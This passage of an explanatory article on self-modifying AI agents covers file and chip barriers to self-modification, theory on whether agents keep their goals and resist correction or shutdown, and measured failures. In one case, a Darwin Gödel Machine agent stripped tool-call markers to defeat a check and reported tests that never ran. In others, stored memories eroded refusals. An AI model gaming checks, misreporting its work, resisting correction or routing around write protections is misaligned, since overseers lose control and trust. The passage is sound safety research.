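File permissions are more useful. An operating system records which accounts can change each file, so an owner can run the agent's commands under an account that can read the scaffold and weights but not write to them. The protection must also cover any setting that determines which files the system loads. Otherwise the agent could save a modified copy of the weights under another name and change the setting to point to it. The agent also must not have administrator powers, since an administrator can make the files writable again.

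If an agent's weights are on a separate server that only accepts and returns text, the agent can't copy them, let alone change them. But some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. An agent with the password for that service and permission to choose which model it runs on can change its weights.

A chip with built-in weights is the most permanent barrier, since changing those weights means manufacturing new chips.

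| Barrier | What the agent can't change | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory that is both writable and executable | the running program's machine instructions | scaffold files, prompts, notes and weights |
| Read-only files | the protected scaffold and weights | notes, unprotected prompts and copies of the weights |
| Weights on a separate server | the weights | scaffold, prompts and notes on the user's computer |
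| Weights built into a chip | the original weights | adapters, scaffold, prompts and notes |

An owner can combine these barriers, for instance by keeping the weights on a server and making the scaffold read-only. But software barriers can have flaws. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that AI labs could no longer guarantee that they could contain their agents.

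Notes appear in every row of the table's last column, and they can change an agent's behaviour considerably. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes a design in which a separate "Reflector" agent studies each failure and writes down a lesson. If a task failed because a request contained a date in the wrong format, the lesson would give the correct format. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves the lesson and adds it to its context. This works even when the weights are locked. The changes can also be harmful. Shao et al. (2026) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that agents' safety alignment degraded after they had accumulated memories.

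Even if an owner deletes the notes file after every session, a coding agent that returns to its earlier work still has a form of memory, because its job is to produce lasting files. It could write "start the test database first" as a comment in the shop's code, and a later session that read the code might follow the advice. To remove this memory completely, the owner would have to stop the agent from ever seeing its earlier work again. People can at least read and delete comments easily, unlike a change spread over millions of weights.

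### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem might seem to show that nobody can reliably stop programs from modifying themselves, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will. The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the theorem in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs compute, such as whether a program ever outputs the number 7. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

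The first half of this is right. Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem covers the results a program computes and not actions such as writing to a file, but a similar proof works for actions. Suppose someone had a checker that could examine any program and correctly determine whether it would ever try to overwrite a certain file of weights. Take any program P that only calculates and never touches files, and build a new program with two steps:

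1. Run P until it finishes.
2. Overwrite the file of weights.

The new program reaches its second step only if P finishes. So for any P, we could find out whether it ever finishes by applying the checker to the new program. But no procedure can determine this for all programs, by an argument that goes back to Turing's 1936 paper, so the checker can't exist.

Write protection works without the checker. The operating system lets P run for any length of time and refuses the write if the two-step program ever reaches its second step, so it doesn't have to predict whether that will happen. In the toy processor, the same protection takes one comparison per store instruction, whatever the rest of the program does.

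The theorem also allows cautious screening. A checker can be right about every program it approves if it may reject any program it can't analyze. For example, it could approve only programs that contain no command for writing to files, but it would then reject many harmless programs, including nearly everything a coding agent produces.

Despite the theorem, people can also prove things about a particular program, such as the one that enforces the write protection. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, behaves exactly as its specification requires. Researchers later proved that it enforces limits on where each program can write. These proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, and they don't cover the larger operating systems most agents run on.

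An owner who wants to allow good changes and block bad ones has to predict how the system will behave after each change, and no procedure can always do this correctly for arbitrary programs. A neural network that reads a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens, so real tests can cover only a tiny sample. An owner can therefore be much more confident of blocking all changes to a file than of blocking only the harmful ones.

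### What an owner gives up

Making a coding agent's scaffold and weights read-only barely limits its day-to-day work. It can correct a shop's tax calculation, for example, without changing either. The disadvantage grows over time, because the agent can't repair a clumsy editing tool in its scaffold or train itself on work it often gets wrong.

*SIA-W* gives a measure of how much performance a system can lose when its weights are locked. The system first improves its scaffold over several generations and, once the scaffold has matured, also trains the model's weights by reinforcement learning on task feedback. On LawBench, a test of classifying legal charges, the combination scored 16 percentage points higher than scaffold changes alone. It also improved results in speeding up graphics processor programs and removing noise from single-cell measurements.

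Developers can lock the weights against the agent and still keep some of the large sixteen-point gain, because it came from training on the task, which engineers can start themselves. This would take more of their time and produce results later, which matters most if an organisation has hundreds of tasks that each need separate training. Similarly, developers can let an agent improve its scaffold in an isolated test system and then deploy the best version as read-only code.

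Notes are harder to give up, because the agents in the simulated bank did much better with them. Blocking every kind of lasting text would limit agents even more, because a coding agent that can't save files can't do its job. Lasting text is therefore the hardest route to close, and closing it would reduce agents' usefulness the most.

An owner can also let an agent edit weights but not deploy the result. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 that improves a very large recommender, a system that selects which items to show users. The agent works in an isolated environment with controlled access to the code, the training platform and the model files. It changes one group of weights at a time and measures the effect on one day's data. It then retests the changes with large effects on other days' data and discards any whose effect reverses.

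The agent evaluated more than 2,000 combinations of edits. Engineers chose which validated candidates to test online and used the results to decide what to release. The agent could deploy an edited model only after an engineer approved it.

The recommender is a separate model, so none of this was self-modification. But the same division of work would suit an agent that edits a copy of its own weights, as Fan and colleagues' model did. Irregular's agent had similar skills and could also deploy the result, so its maintenance job ended with unapproved new weights in use.

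## Would an agent that can modify itself keep its goals?

An owner who lets an agent change its own code and weights relies on it to choose good changes. A bad change to an editing tool makes the agent worse at its job, but a change to its goals could lead it to do a different job.

Most theoretical work on this question represents an agent's goals as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. If an action is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 10 or one worth 4, its expected utility is 7.

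### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument that agents would keep their goals, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent judges every action, including a change to itself, by the goals it has now.
2. If its goals change, it will later work towards the new ones, which usually serves its present goals worse.
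3. So the agent will usually reject a change to its goals.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that takes up burning books because an arsonist suggests it. After such a change, the agent would rate every fire highly. But it has to decide whether to change while it still values books, so those later ratings don't count in favour of the change.

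In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström argues that a very intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and change them, but would rarely or never do so. He disagrees that it would eventually notice that a goal such as making paperclips is pointless, because it would have only its present goals to judge by. An agent that wants to make paperclips would have reason to keep that goal, since giving it up would probably mean fewer paperclips.

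*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists goal preservation among the suggested "convergent" goals, which are useful for achieving a very wide range of other goals. If this is right, we can predict that an agent will tend to preserve its goals without knowing what they are.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function is physically stored in the machine. In one, the agent's utility function refers to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time its stored utility function spends at zero. In another, the agent might delete part of a very large utility function to save memory, if it expects never to need that part.

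The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more realistic. Suppose a rival can steal 10 units from an agent, and retaliating would use up another 3. Once the theft has happened, retaliating would raise the agent's loss to 13, so the agent won't do it. A rival who knows this will steal. But if the agent changes its utility function to value retaliation and proves this to the rival, the rival may decide not to steal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a cooperative example, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it. In both examples the agent still judges the change by its present goals, as the first premise requires, and accepts it because adopting the new goals serves the present ones better.

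The argument also applies to changes that other people want to make. Omohundro expects a chess-playing robot to resist being turned off, because a robot that is off wins no games. He also expects a capable agent to work around barriers to improving itself. If its code were protected, it might build an interpreter on top of that code and make its changes there, much as a ZX81 could run new BASIC programs even though its BASIC interpreter was stored on a read-only chip.

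Researchers disagree about how strongly this argument predicts what an agent will do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which discusses the similar argument for self-preservation, points out that an agent may be unlikely to pursue something that would help with one goal, because it can have other goals that conflict. For example, an agent might aim both to fix bugs and to follow its owner's instructions. If the owner asks it to write documentation instead of fixing bugs, the goal of following instructions gives it a reason to accept the change. The philosopher Gallow has argued that agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards self-preservation and similar behaviour, but not certain to show it. He still found a bias towards preserving desires, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026).

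### Three ways of valuing the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) states Omohundro's argument mathematically and finds that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step in the paper's model, an agent acts and also selects the utility function or policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) it will use at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time. This deliberately exaggerates what real systems can do, so that a proof that the agent won't make harmful changes also covers agents less able to make them.

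Suppose an agent can either keep its goal and earn 10 units towards it, or adopt a new goal that rates every outcome at 100. The new goal would give it no reason to choose one action over another, so we'll assume it would earn nothing towards the old goal.

| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Adopt the new goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the goals it will have then | 10 | 100 | adopts the new goal |
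| Ignorant | by its present goals, assuming that its behaviour won't change | 10 | 10 | could do either |
| Realistic | by its present goals, allowing for changes in its behaviour | 10 | 0 | keeps its goal |

In symbols, let *u* and *π* be the agent's present utility function and policy, and let *u*′ and *π*′ be the ones it selects for the next step. The value of an action is then

hedonistic: E[*u*′ + *γV*(*π*)]

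ignorant: E[*u* + *γV*(*π*)]

realistic: E[*u* + *γV*(*π*′)]

where *V* is the value of everything that follows, calculated in the same way. The discount factor *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later utility count for less. If *γ* is 0.9, one unit of utility counts as 0.9 if it comes a step later and as 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic agent with a chess program that sends its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. They prove that a hedonistic agent gets the highest possible value by always making this change. Afterwards, winning at chess no longer affects its utility. In the worst case, it would act only to survive and keep its new utility function, which could make it hard to stop.

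The ignorant agent has no such incentive, but it also doesn't recognise that changing itself will affect what it does later. It is indifferent between changing and staying the same, so it may damage itself by accident. Irregular's maintenance agent ran a similar risk when it replaced the weights it shared with an application.

For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. Their model gives every situation the agent might meet a nonzero probability, so adopting a policy that would act worse in any of them lowers expected utility. An agent that has acted optimally so far therefore won't adopt one. It can still make harmless changes, such as making its program run faster.

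In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker version for agents that modify themselves only if they strictly gain from it. The newer theorem also covers agents that choose at random between equally good options.

The theorem shows only that the agent will keep its original goal. The realistic chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, but it might tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins that never happened. And if the designers specified the wrong goal, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. Suppose a company tells an agent to close as many customer complaints as possible, then wants to replace this goal with solving customers' problems. If the agent expects to close 1,000 complaints under the old goal and 600 under the new one, it will prefer to keep the old one. Everitt and colleagues name this resistance as the realistic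 agent's main risk. They add that an agent designed to learn its goals gradually might modify itself to stop learning.

### Small mistakes that grow

The safe result also assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) dropped this assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They considered an agent whose expected utility starts within a small distance *ε* of the best possible. In their model, each step brings between 0 and 1 units of utility, so the most an agent can expect from any point onwards is 1/(1 − *γ*).

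They prove that by step *t*, the agent's changes to itself can cost it up to

min(*ε*/*γ*^(*t* − 1), 1/(1 − *γ*))

With *γ* = 0.9, the agent can expect at most 10 units. If *ε* is 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the start, about 0.24 at step 31 and 1.9 at step 51. By step 67 the possible loss reaches the full 10 units, so the agent may have become completely useless.

Discounting makes this possible. At the first step, a loss of 10 units that begins at step 67 counts as 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 can choose a modification that will ruin it at step 67, and the choice still counts as nearly optimal. The less an agent values the future, the sooner this can happen. With the same *ε*, an agent with a *γ* of 0.5 could be useless by step 9, and one with a *γ* of 0.99 by step 918. An equally imperfect agent that can't modify itself stays within 0.01 of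 the best at every step.

Other flaws don't grow this way. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too strong a preference for early rewards. If the utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step and *γ* is 0.9, the loss is never more than 0.2, however long the agent runs. Such an agent never makes a change that looks worse by its own nearly correct standards, so the error stays the same size.

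Real systems make mistakes in choosing actions, so the result for imperfect choosers is more relevant. But it describes a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that no one can step in to correct the agent. They see their result as a reason for more research on keeping AI systems correctable. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would resist being corrected.

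### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine deals with mistaken changes by allowing no change without a proof. *Gödel Machines* describes the machine as starting with an ordinary problem-solving program, which may be rather poor, and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms (statements it takes as given) about the machine's hardware, its entire initial code and its utility function. *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's overview of the history of AI, adds that the axioms include whatever is known about the environment.

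The searcher works through possible pairs of a proof and a new program, looking for a proof that switching to the new program now would bring more expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine switches.

Under Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and utility function. Before making a rewrite, the machine must prove that doing so is better than continuing to search, which includes every rewrite it might find later. Suppose one rewrite would save 1,000 seconds of computing but delete the proof searcher, while further searching would on average lead to a rewrite that saves 5,000. The machine can't prove the first rewrite is better than waiting, so it doesn't make it. The same rule protects the machine's goals, because it can change its utility function only after proving that the change is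 useful by its current one.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve, because the machine makes only those changes it can prove are helpful. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber argues that if there is no provably useful rewrite, humans won't find one either. That is true of provable improvements, but programmers find most improvements by testing.

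No practical version of the machine exists, mainly because nobody can write the axioms. To prove that a new editing tool would help a coding agent, the machine would need a formal description of future bug reports from users and of how a model with billions of weights will respond to them. Better theorem provers would shorten the search for a proof, but they can't supply this description. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine of Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues replace the proof with tests on coding tasks. Unlike the proof, these tests don't cover everything the agent does afterwards.

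### The Löbian obstacle

Even with perfect axioms, an agent that relies on proofs has trouble approving a new version of itself. Before changing its code, it would want to know that everything the new version proves will be true. But it can't even prove that its present reasoning is sound, as Weaver points out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

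Let *T* be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that for any sentence *φ*:

If *T* proves "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true", then *T* proves *φ*.

A theory *T* cannot safely assert that whatever it proves is true. For example, let *φ* be "0 = 1". If *T* proved "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1, which would make it useless. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can show that its proof of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove that statement.

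The proof uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself, like the ones Gödel used in 1931. *S* means "if *T* proves *S*, then *φ*". We assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*".

1. Suppose *T* proves *S*. It can check that proof, so it also proves "*T* proves *S*". Together with *S* itself, this gives a proof of *φ*.
2. *T* can carry out the reasoning in step 1. It therefore proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves *φ*".
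3. Combining this with our assumption, *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *φ*". But that is *S*, so *T* has proved *S*.
4. By step 1, *T* therefore proves *φ*.

Suppose an agent A takes an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. It wants to replace itself with B, a faster agent that follows the same rule. A can't list everything B will do, because it would have to do all of B's thinking itself, so it needs a general argument. A knows that if B takes some action, *T* proves that the action is safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, A has to prove "if *T* proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".

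By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that the action is safe. The same reasoning works for any action B might consider, including deleting every customer's data. So either A can't approve B, or A's theory proves that every action is safe. A has this problem even though B reasons exactly as A does.

A could use a stronger theory than B. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with an extra axiom stating that everything *T*₀ proves is true. If A uses *T*₁, it can approve a B that uses *T*₀. But B can't approve a successor that also uses *T*₀, so the next agent would need a weaker theory. An agent that starts with *T*₁₀₀ can go through 100 generations before it reaches *T*₀, but each generation can prove less than the one before, even though the changes are supposed to improve the agent. A proof-based agent that changed its code as often as Hope, the deployed copy of Ouroboros, would need more than a thousand levels.

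### Proposed ways out

One option is to limit what the new version may do. Weaver suggests using B only as a theorem-proving assistant, or letting the machine rewrite only certain parts of its code. If B hands over complete proofs, A can check each one and doesn't have to trust B's reasoning in general. But the part of A that checks proofs and takes actions never improves. Weaver also offers a solution based on a non-standard notion of when a statement is "assertible", which lets an agent affirm its own reasoning in a weaker sense than truth.

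Other approaches change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can reason about themselves. It presents two alternatives that avoid the obstacle and are still meant to suit rational agents in the outside world. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system that makes reasoned estimates without full proofs might be able to trust itself, but nobody yet has a clear picture of how such an estimator would work.

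The most developed approach uses probabilities. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong noted that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and an agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need a proof of safety. Such an agent might still want to change itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, discuss a case in which a being that can predict an agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads.

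Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45. After heads, paying only loses money, and the usual theories of rational choice recommend refusing. An agent that follows one of them would therefore have a reason to modify itself before the toss so that it will pay. Updateless decision theory removes this reason by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

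Demski and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that an agent using this theory never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the easiest version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. They find this version unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later decision.

In a more realistic version, the agent makes one decision at a time and knows only what rule its later self will follow. The proof for this version needs much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification can change the response to only one observation and can't force further modifications. The agent must also be able to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call their results mathematical sketches and expect even the next, more realistic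 results to be "woefully unrealistic".

The obstacle doesn't affect the self-modifying agents of 2025 and 2026, because none of them has to prove that a change is safe. They can keep changing themselves indefinitely, but without the guarantee Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for.

### Do real systems have utility functions?

All these theorems describe an agent that can consult a definite utility function when it considers a change. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects that this picture began as an idealised model of human decision makers, and that AI development doesn't have to follow it. A coding agent built on a language model has no file that contains its utility function. Its goals depend on its weights, prompt and notes, and it can fail to keep them. For instance, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that some models abandoned an assigned goal after taking over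 from another model that had drifted from it.

This matters for Omohundro's first premise because an agent that can't read its own goals can't easily check whether an edit will preserve them. For example, Fan and colleagues' model ran maths tests on its edits, but these wouldn't have shown whether its goals had changed.

Omohundro anticipated part of this objection. He accepts that early systems may have goals buried in complicated algorithms, but he expects them to work out what those goals are before modifying themselves. He also argues that inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever without ever being better off. A self-improving system would look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them, until it behaved as if it were maximising a utility function.

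That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Everitt and colleagues point out that, at least for an agent that can't modify itself, any policy maximises some utility function. We can define one that assigns the highest utility whenever the agent does what its policy prescribes. In this sense, even a system that pursued paperclips on Mondays and stamps on Tuesdays would be maximising a utility function. So describing a system this way doesn't tell us whether it would protect anything we would recognise as a goal.

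Southan, Ward and Semler raise a different objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons the goal of making paperclips doesn't violate this requirement, because it no longer has that goal. They conclude that abandoning a goal is not irrational, and that rationality alone gives an agent no reason to preserve its goals.

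Defenders reply that giving up the goal is itself an action, which the agent takes while it still has the goal. If it wants many paperclips to exist next year, and expects that dropping the goal will lead to fewer, it has a reason now to keep the goal. An agent that cares only about the current step has no such reason, so the disagreement is partly about which kind of agent people will build. A commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a post about the paper, thinks people will probably build the kind that judges the future by its present values. The commenter's reasons are that humans are roughly like this, that current AI systems seem a little like it, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't.

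The last of these reasons is the most persuasive, because an agent that works on a project for months has to keep aiming at the same result. But a goal can last that long without the agent protecting it. In a frozen model with a fixed prompt, the goal may last only because nothing has changed it.

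## What has gone wrong in self-modifying agents, and which safeguards are used?

The failures researchers have recorded in self-modifying agents look more like bad engineering than a change of goals. For instance, an agent finds a way around a test, or learns a behavior on one task that causes harm on the next.

### A perfect score for removing the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. Its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes reported using tools it hadn't used. When its context grew very long, the model would write out a command and an invented result as ordinary text. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine* by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped build the system, these invented results stayed in the agent's context, so it later treated untested code as tested.

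Zhang and colleagues ran the system on this problem for 150 rounds and tested each new agent on three programming tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for not inventing tool use. Once it stopped doing so, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

The agent's code added markers to the record of every real tool call, and the model could see these records in its context. If the model made up a record, it was likely to copy the markers too. A checking program therefore searched the model's own text for markers and treated any it found as a sign that the model had invented a tool call.

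The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67, which is what an agent would get with full marks on two tasks and 1 point on the third. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and then tried to stop the model from inventing results, for example by deleting made-up tool calls from its output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes. It had stopped adding the markers to the records, although it had been instructed not to change the markers. The model then had no markers to copy, so the checking program found none, whether or not the model was still inventing results.

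Zhang and colleagues discovered this because the system keeps a record of every change to every agent's code. A comment in the code described this change as a switch from text markers to a "structured format", which a busy reviewer might have approved as tidying up. The code doesn't show whether the model made the change to defeat the check, but a search that favours high scores will favour a loophole whether or not it was intended.

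One safeguard is a test that the agent can't edit. Zhang and colleagues partly did this by hiding the checking functions from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agent could see them. But the agent could still edit the code that contained the markers, so it could tamper with the evidence without changing the test. It would be safer to keep the evidence outside the agent too, for example by having the operating system record which commands actually ran.

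In the main experiments of *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues did not let agents change the tests, the model or the rule for choosing parents. They write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change these too, and in a preliminary experiment they let agents modify the rule for choosing parents. Giving agents control of the tests would be much riskier, because changing how the tests are scored is usually easier than doing better work.

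Both projects also run their agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The Darwin Gödel Machine's sandbox has strict time limits and restricted web access. Sandboxing reduces the damage that a bad change can do to other systems, but it doesn't correct the change itself.

### Lessons that make an agent less careful

A fixed test can detect harmful changes only in the behavior it measures. For example, an agent tested only on repairing software can improve its score while becoming more willing to write malware. Shao et al. looked for such side effects in 2025 and named them "misevolution".

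In one experiment, researchers had a coding agent work on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and save the strategies it had learned. They then asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the saved strategies, but 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests that led to harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases with the saved strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

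An agent can also learn from its memory to chase good ratings. Shao et al. simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved well at first, but between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund and the customer gave it a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, and its safety fell sharply. In another test, a medical agent whose memory contained good ratings for reassuring people told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply.

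The medical example comes from a set of 40 cases with memories that the researchers wrote. Without the memories, no model gave an unsafe answer, but with them, several leading models did so more than 60 per cent of the time. These rates show how strongly a misleading memory can affect an agent, but not how often agents form such memories on their own.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) applied the same kind of test to 11 newer models. In the customer service cases, adding the memories raised the share of unsafe answers from at most 10 per cent to at least 90 per cent in ten of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields tested, with or without the memories. Each field had only ten cases, but the difference between models is too large to be due to chance.

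In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, a separate group (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless memories are enough to cause the problem. Agents using seven different models collected experience only from harmless tasks. All seven models then became more likely to comply with harmful requests on three test sets. The share of harmful web tasks that the agent carried out rose from 37 to 50 per cent with GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

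Memories also make the prompt longer, which can itself affect a model. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38 per cent of the harmful web tasks, almost the same as before, compared with 51 per cent with memories built up during use. They think the memories cause the problem because they contain many examples of how to complete a task but none of when to decline one. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

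Part of the increase comes from greater skill. In a minority of the cases that Zhao and colleagues examined, the memory mainly showed the agent how to format its actions, so it completed a harmful task that it would previously have failed. This was the main cause in 39 per cent of the household cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in only 9 per cent of its web cases. An owner would want to know about these failures too, but only the other cases suggest that the agent had become less cautious.

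Adding examples of refusals to the memory made the agents safer, but they also refused more harmless requests. A simpler remedy is to delete the accumulated memory. This substantially reduced unsafe behaviour in *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for this problem, but the agent would also lose any useful lessons it had saved.

### Tools, workflows and weights

An agent that saves its own tools can reuse a mistake many times. Shao et al. gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, and the second needed more care. For example, an agent might first write a tool for unpacking archive files, then use it on an archive built to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, an average of 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool was flawed or because the agent used it without the necessary checks. Some of these failures are ordinary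 insecure programming, since an agent that wrote a new tool each time might make the same mistake.

A flaw in a saved tool does harm only if the agent later finds the tool and uses it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills, with malicious tasks among the training material. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in a new session, and 15 went on to cause harm.

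Changes to the way an agent organises its work can have similar effects. Shao et al. used an automatic search to improve a simple agent that wrote one answer to each coding task. The search produced a version that wrote three answers and picked the best. The share of harmful coding requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, apparently because the final step tended to select detailed answers over refusals. If it always did so, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals. This would happen 4.8 per cent of the time if each attempt had an independent 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal. The comparison is rough because refusals of the same request are unlikely to be fully independent.

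Shao et al. also studied models that trained on tasks they set themselves. All of them became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Two models that the researchers tested every ten steps got worse gradually, unlike the sudden collapse in customer service. Another agent, which had trained itself to operate a computer, lost its habit of avoiding fraudulent websites.

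*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) found the same pattern in three model families. The models refused 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests at first and about 70 to 75 per cent after 500 steps, with most of the drop in the first 200. Such training is only a partial case of self-modification. To repair the damage, an owner has to restore the old weights or retrain the model, since deleting a file of notes won't undo it.

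### How much is due to self-modification?

Agents don't behave the same way every time, so a failure after a change may have nothing to do with the change. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by running agents in pairs. Both agents acted as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to the user's emails, calendar, bank records and medical records. Only one could change its own instructions, memory procedures or tools, which it could do after each early task. The researchers then stopped it from changing itself further and gave both agents the same later tasks.

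The self-modifying agents completed 47.2 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the fixed agents. But the self-modifying agents behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the fixed agents did so in none. One agent had written a tool that hid private details only if someone turned that option on.

The difference between 316 and zero exaggerates the effect, because a program kept rewriting the tasks to find ones on which only the self-modifying agent failed. Das and colleagues also report that, across all the versions of the tasks that the program tried, the self-modifying agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the fixed ones in 833 (24 per cent). Even this difference may be too large, since the program was looking for tasks that the self-modifying agents would fail. The results are still good evidence that ordinary feedback can make such agents less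 safe.

Self-modification doesn't always have this effect. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes agents that spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and could rewrite their own file of core instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. All four resisted the instructions at least as well as before, and the weakest model followed 33 per cent of them, down from 53 per cent. This is probably because many popular posts on the forum warned about security. The experiment tested only one rewritten file, but it suggests that what an agent learns from matters as much as its freedom to change.

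### Reminders and monitors

Most of the fixes that Shao et al. tried were short reminders in the agent's instructions.

| What had changed | Fix | Measure | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | tell the agent that memories are only for reference | harmful coding requests refused | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | tell the step that picks an answer to consider safety | harmful coding requests refused | 5.6% | 13.1% |
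| Weights | extra safety training afterwards | safe answers | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Tools from the internet | tell the agent to reject unsafe code | malicious code refused by Qwen3-235B | 7.3% | 69.0% |

All four fixes helped, but none of the first three fully reversed the agent's decline. Even after the large improvement in the last row, the agent still accepts nearly a third of malicious programs.

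A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can catch some of the remaining failures. Das and colleagues built one that stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the failures from changed instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent of those from tools. When the fault is in a tool's code, the model's reasoning can look normal. The monitor also needs access to the reasoning, which some companies encrypt.

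A more direct approach is to make safe behaviour part of the fixed test. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose scores in the main experiments depended only on coding. If every new version also had to refuse a set of harmful requests, the system could reject unsafe versions before they produced descendants. But as the marker case shows, a system that searches for high scores may find a way to pass the safety test without being safe.

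### Faults that outlast their source

The problems described so far can happen without an attacker. But people outside a project can also influence how an agent develops, because agents often improve themselves on test material published by others.

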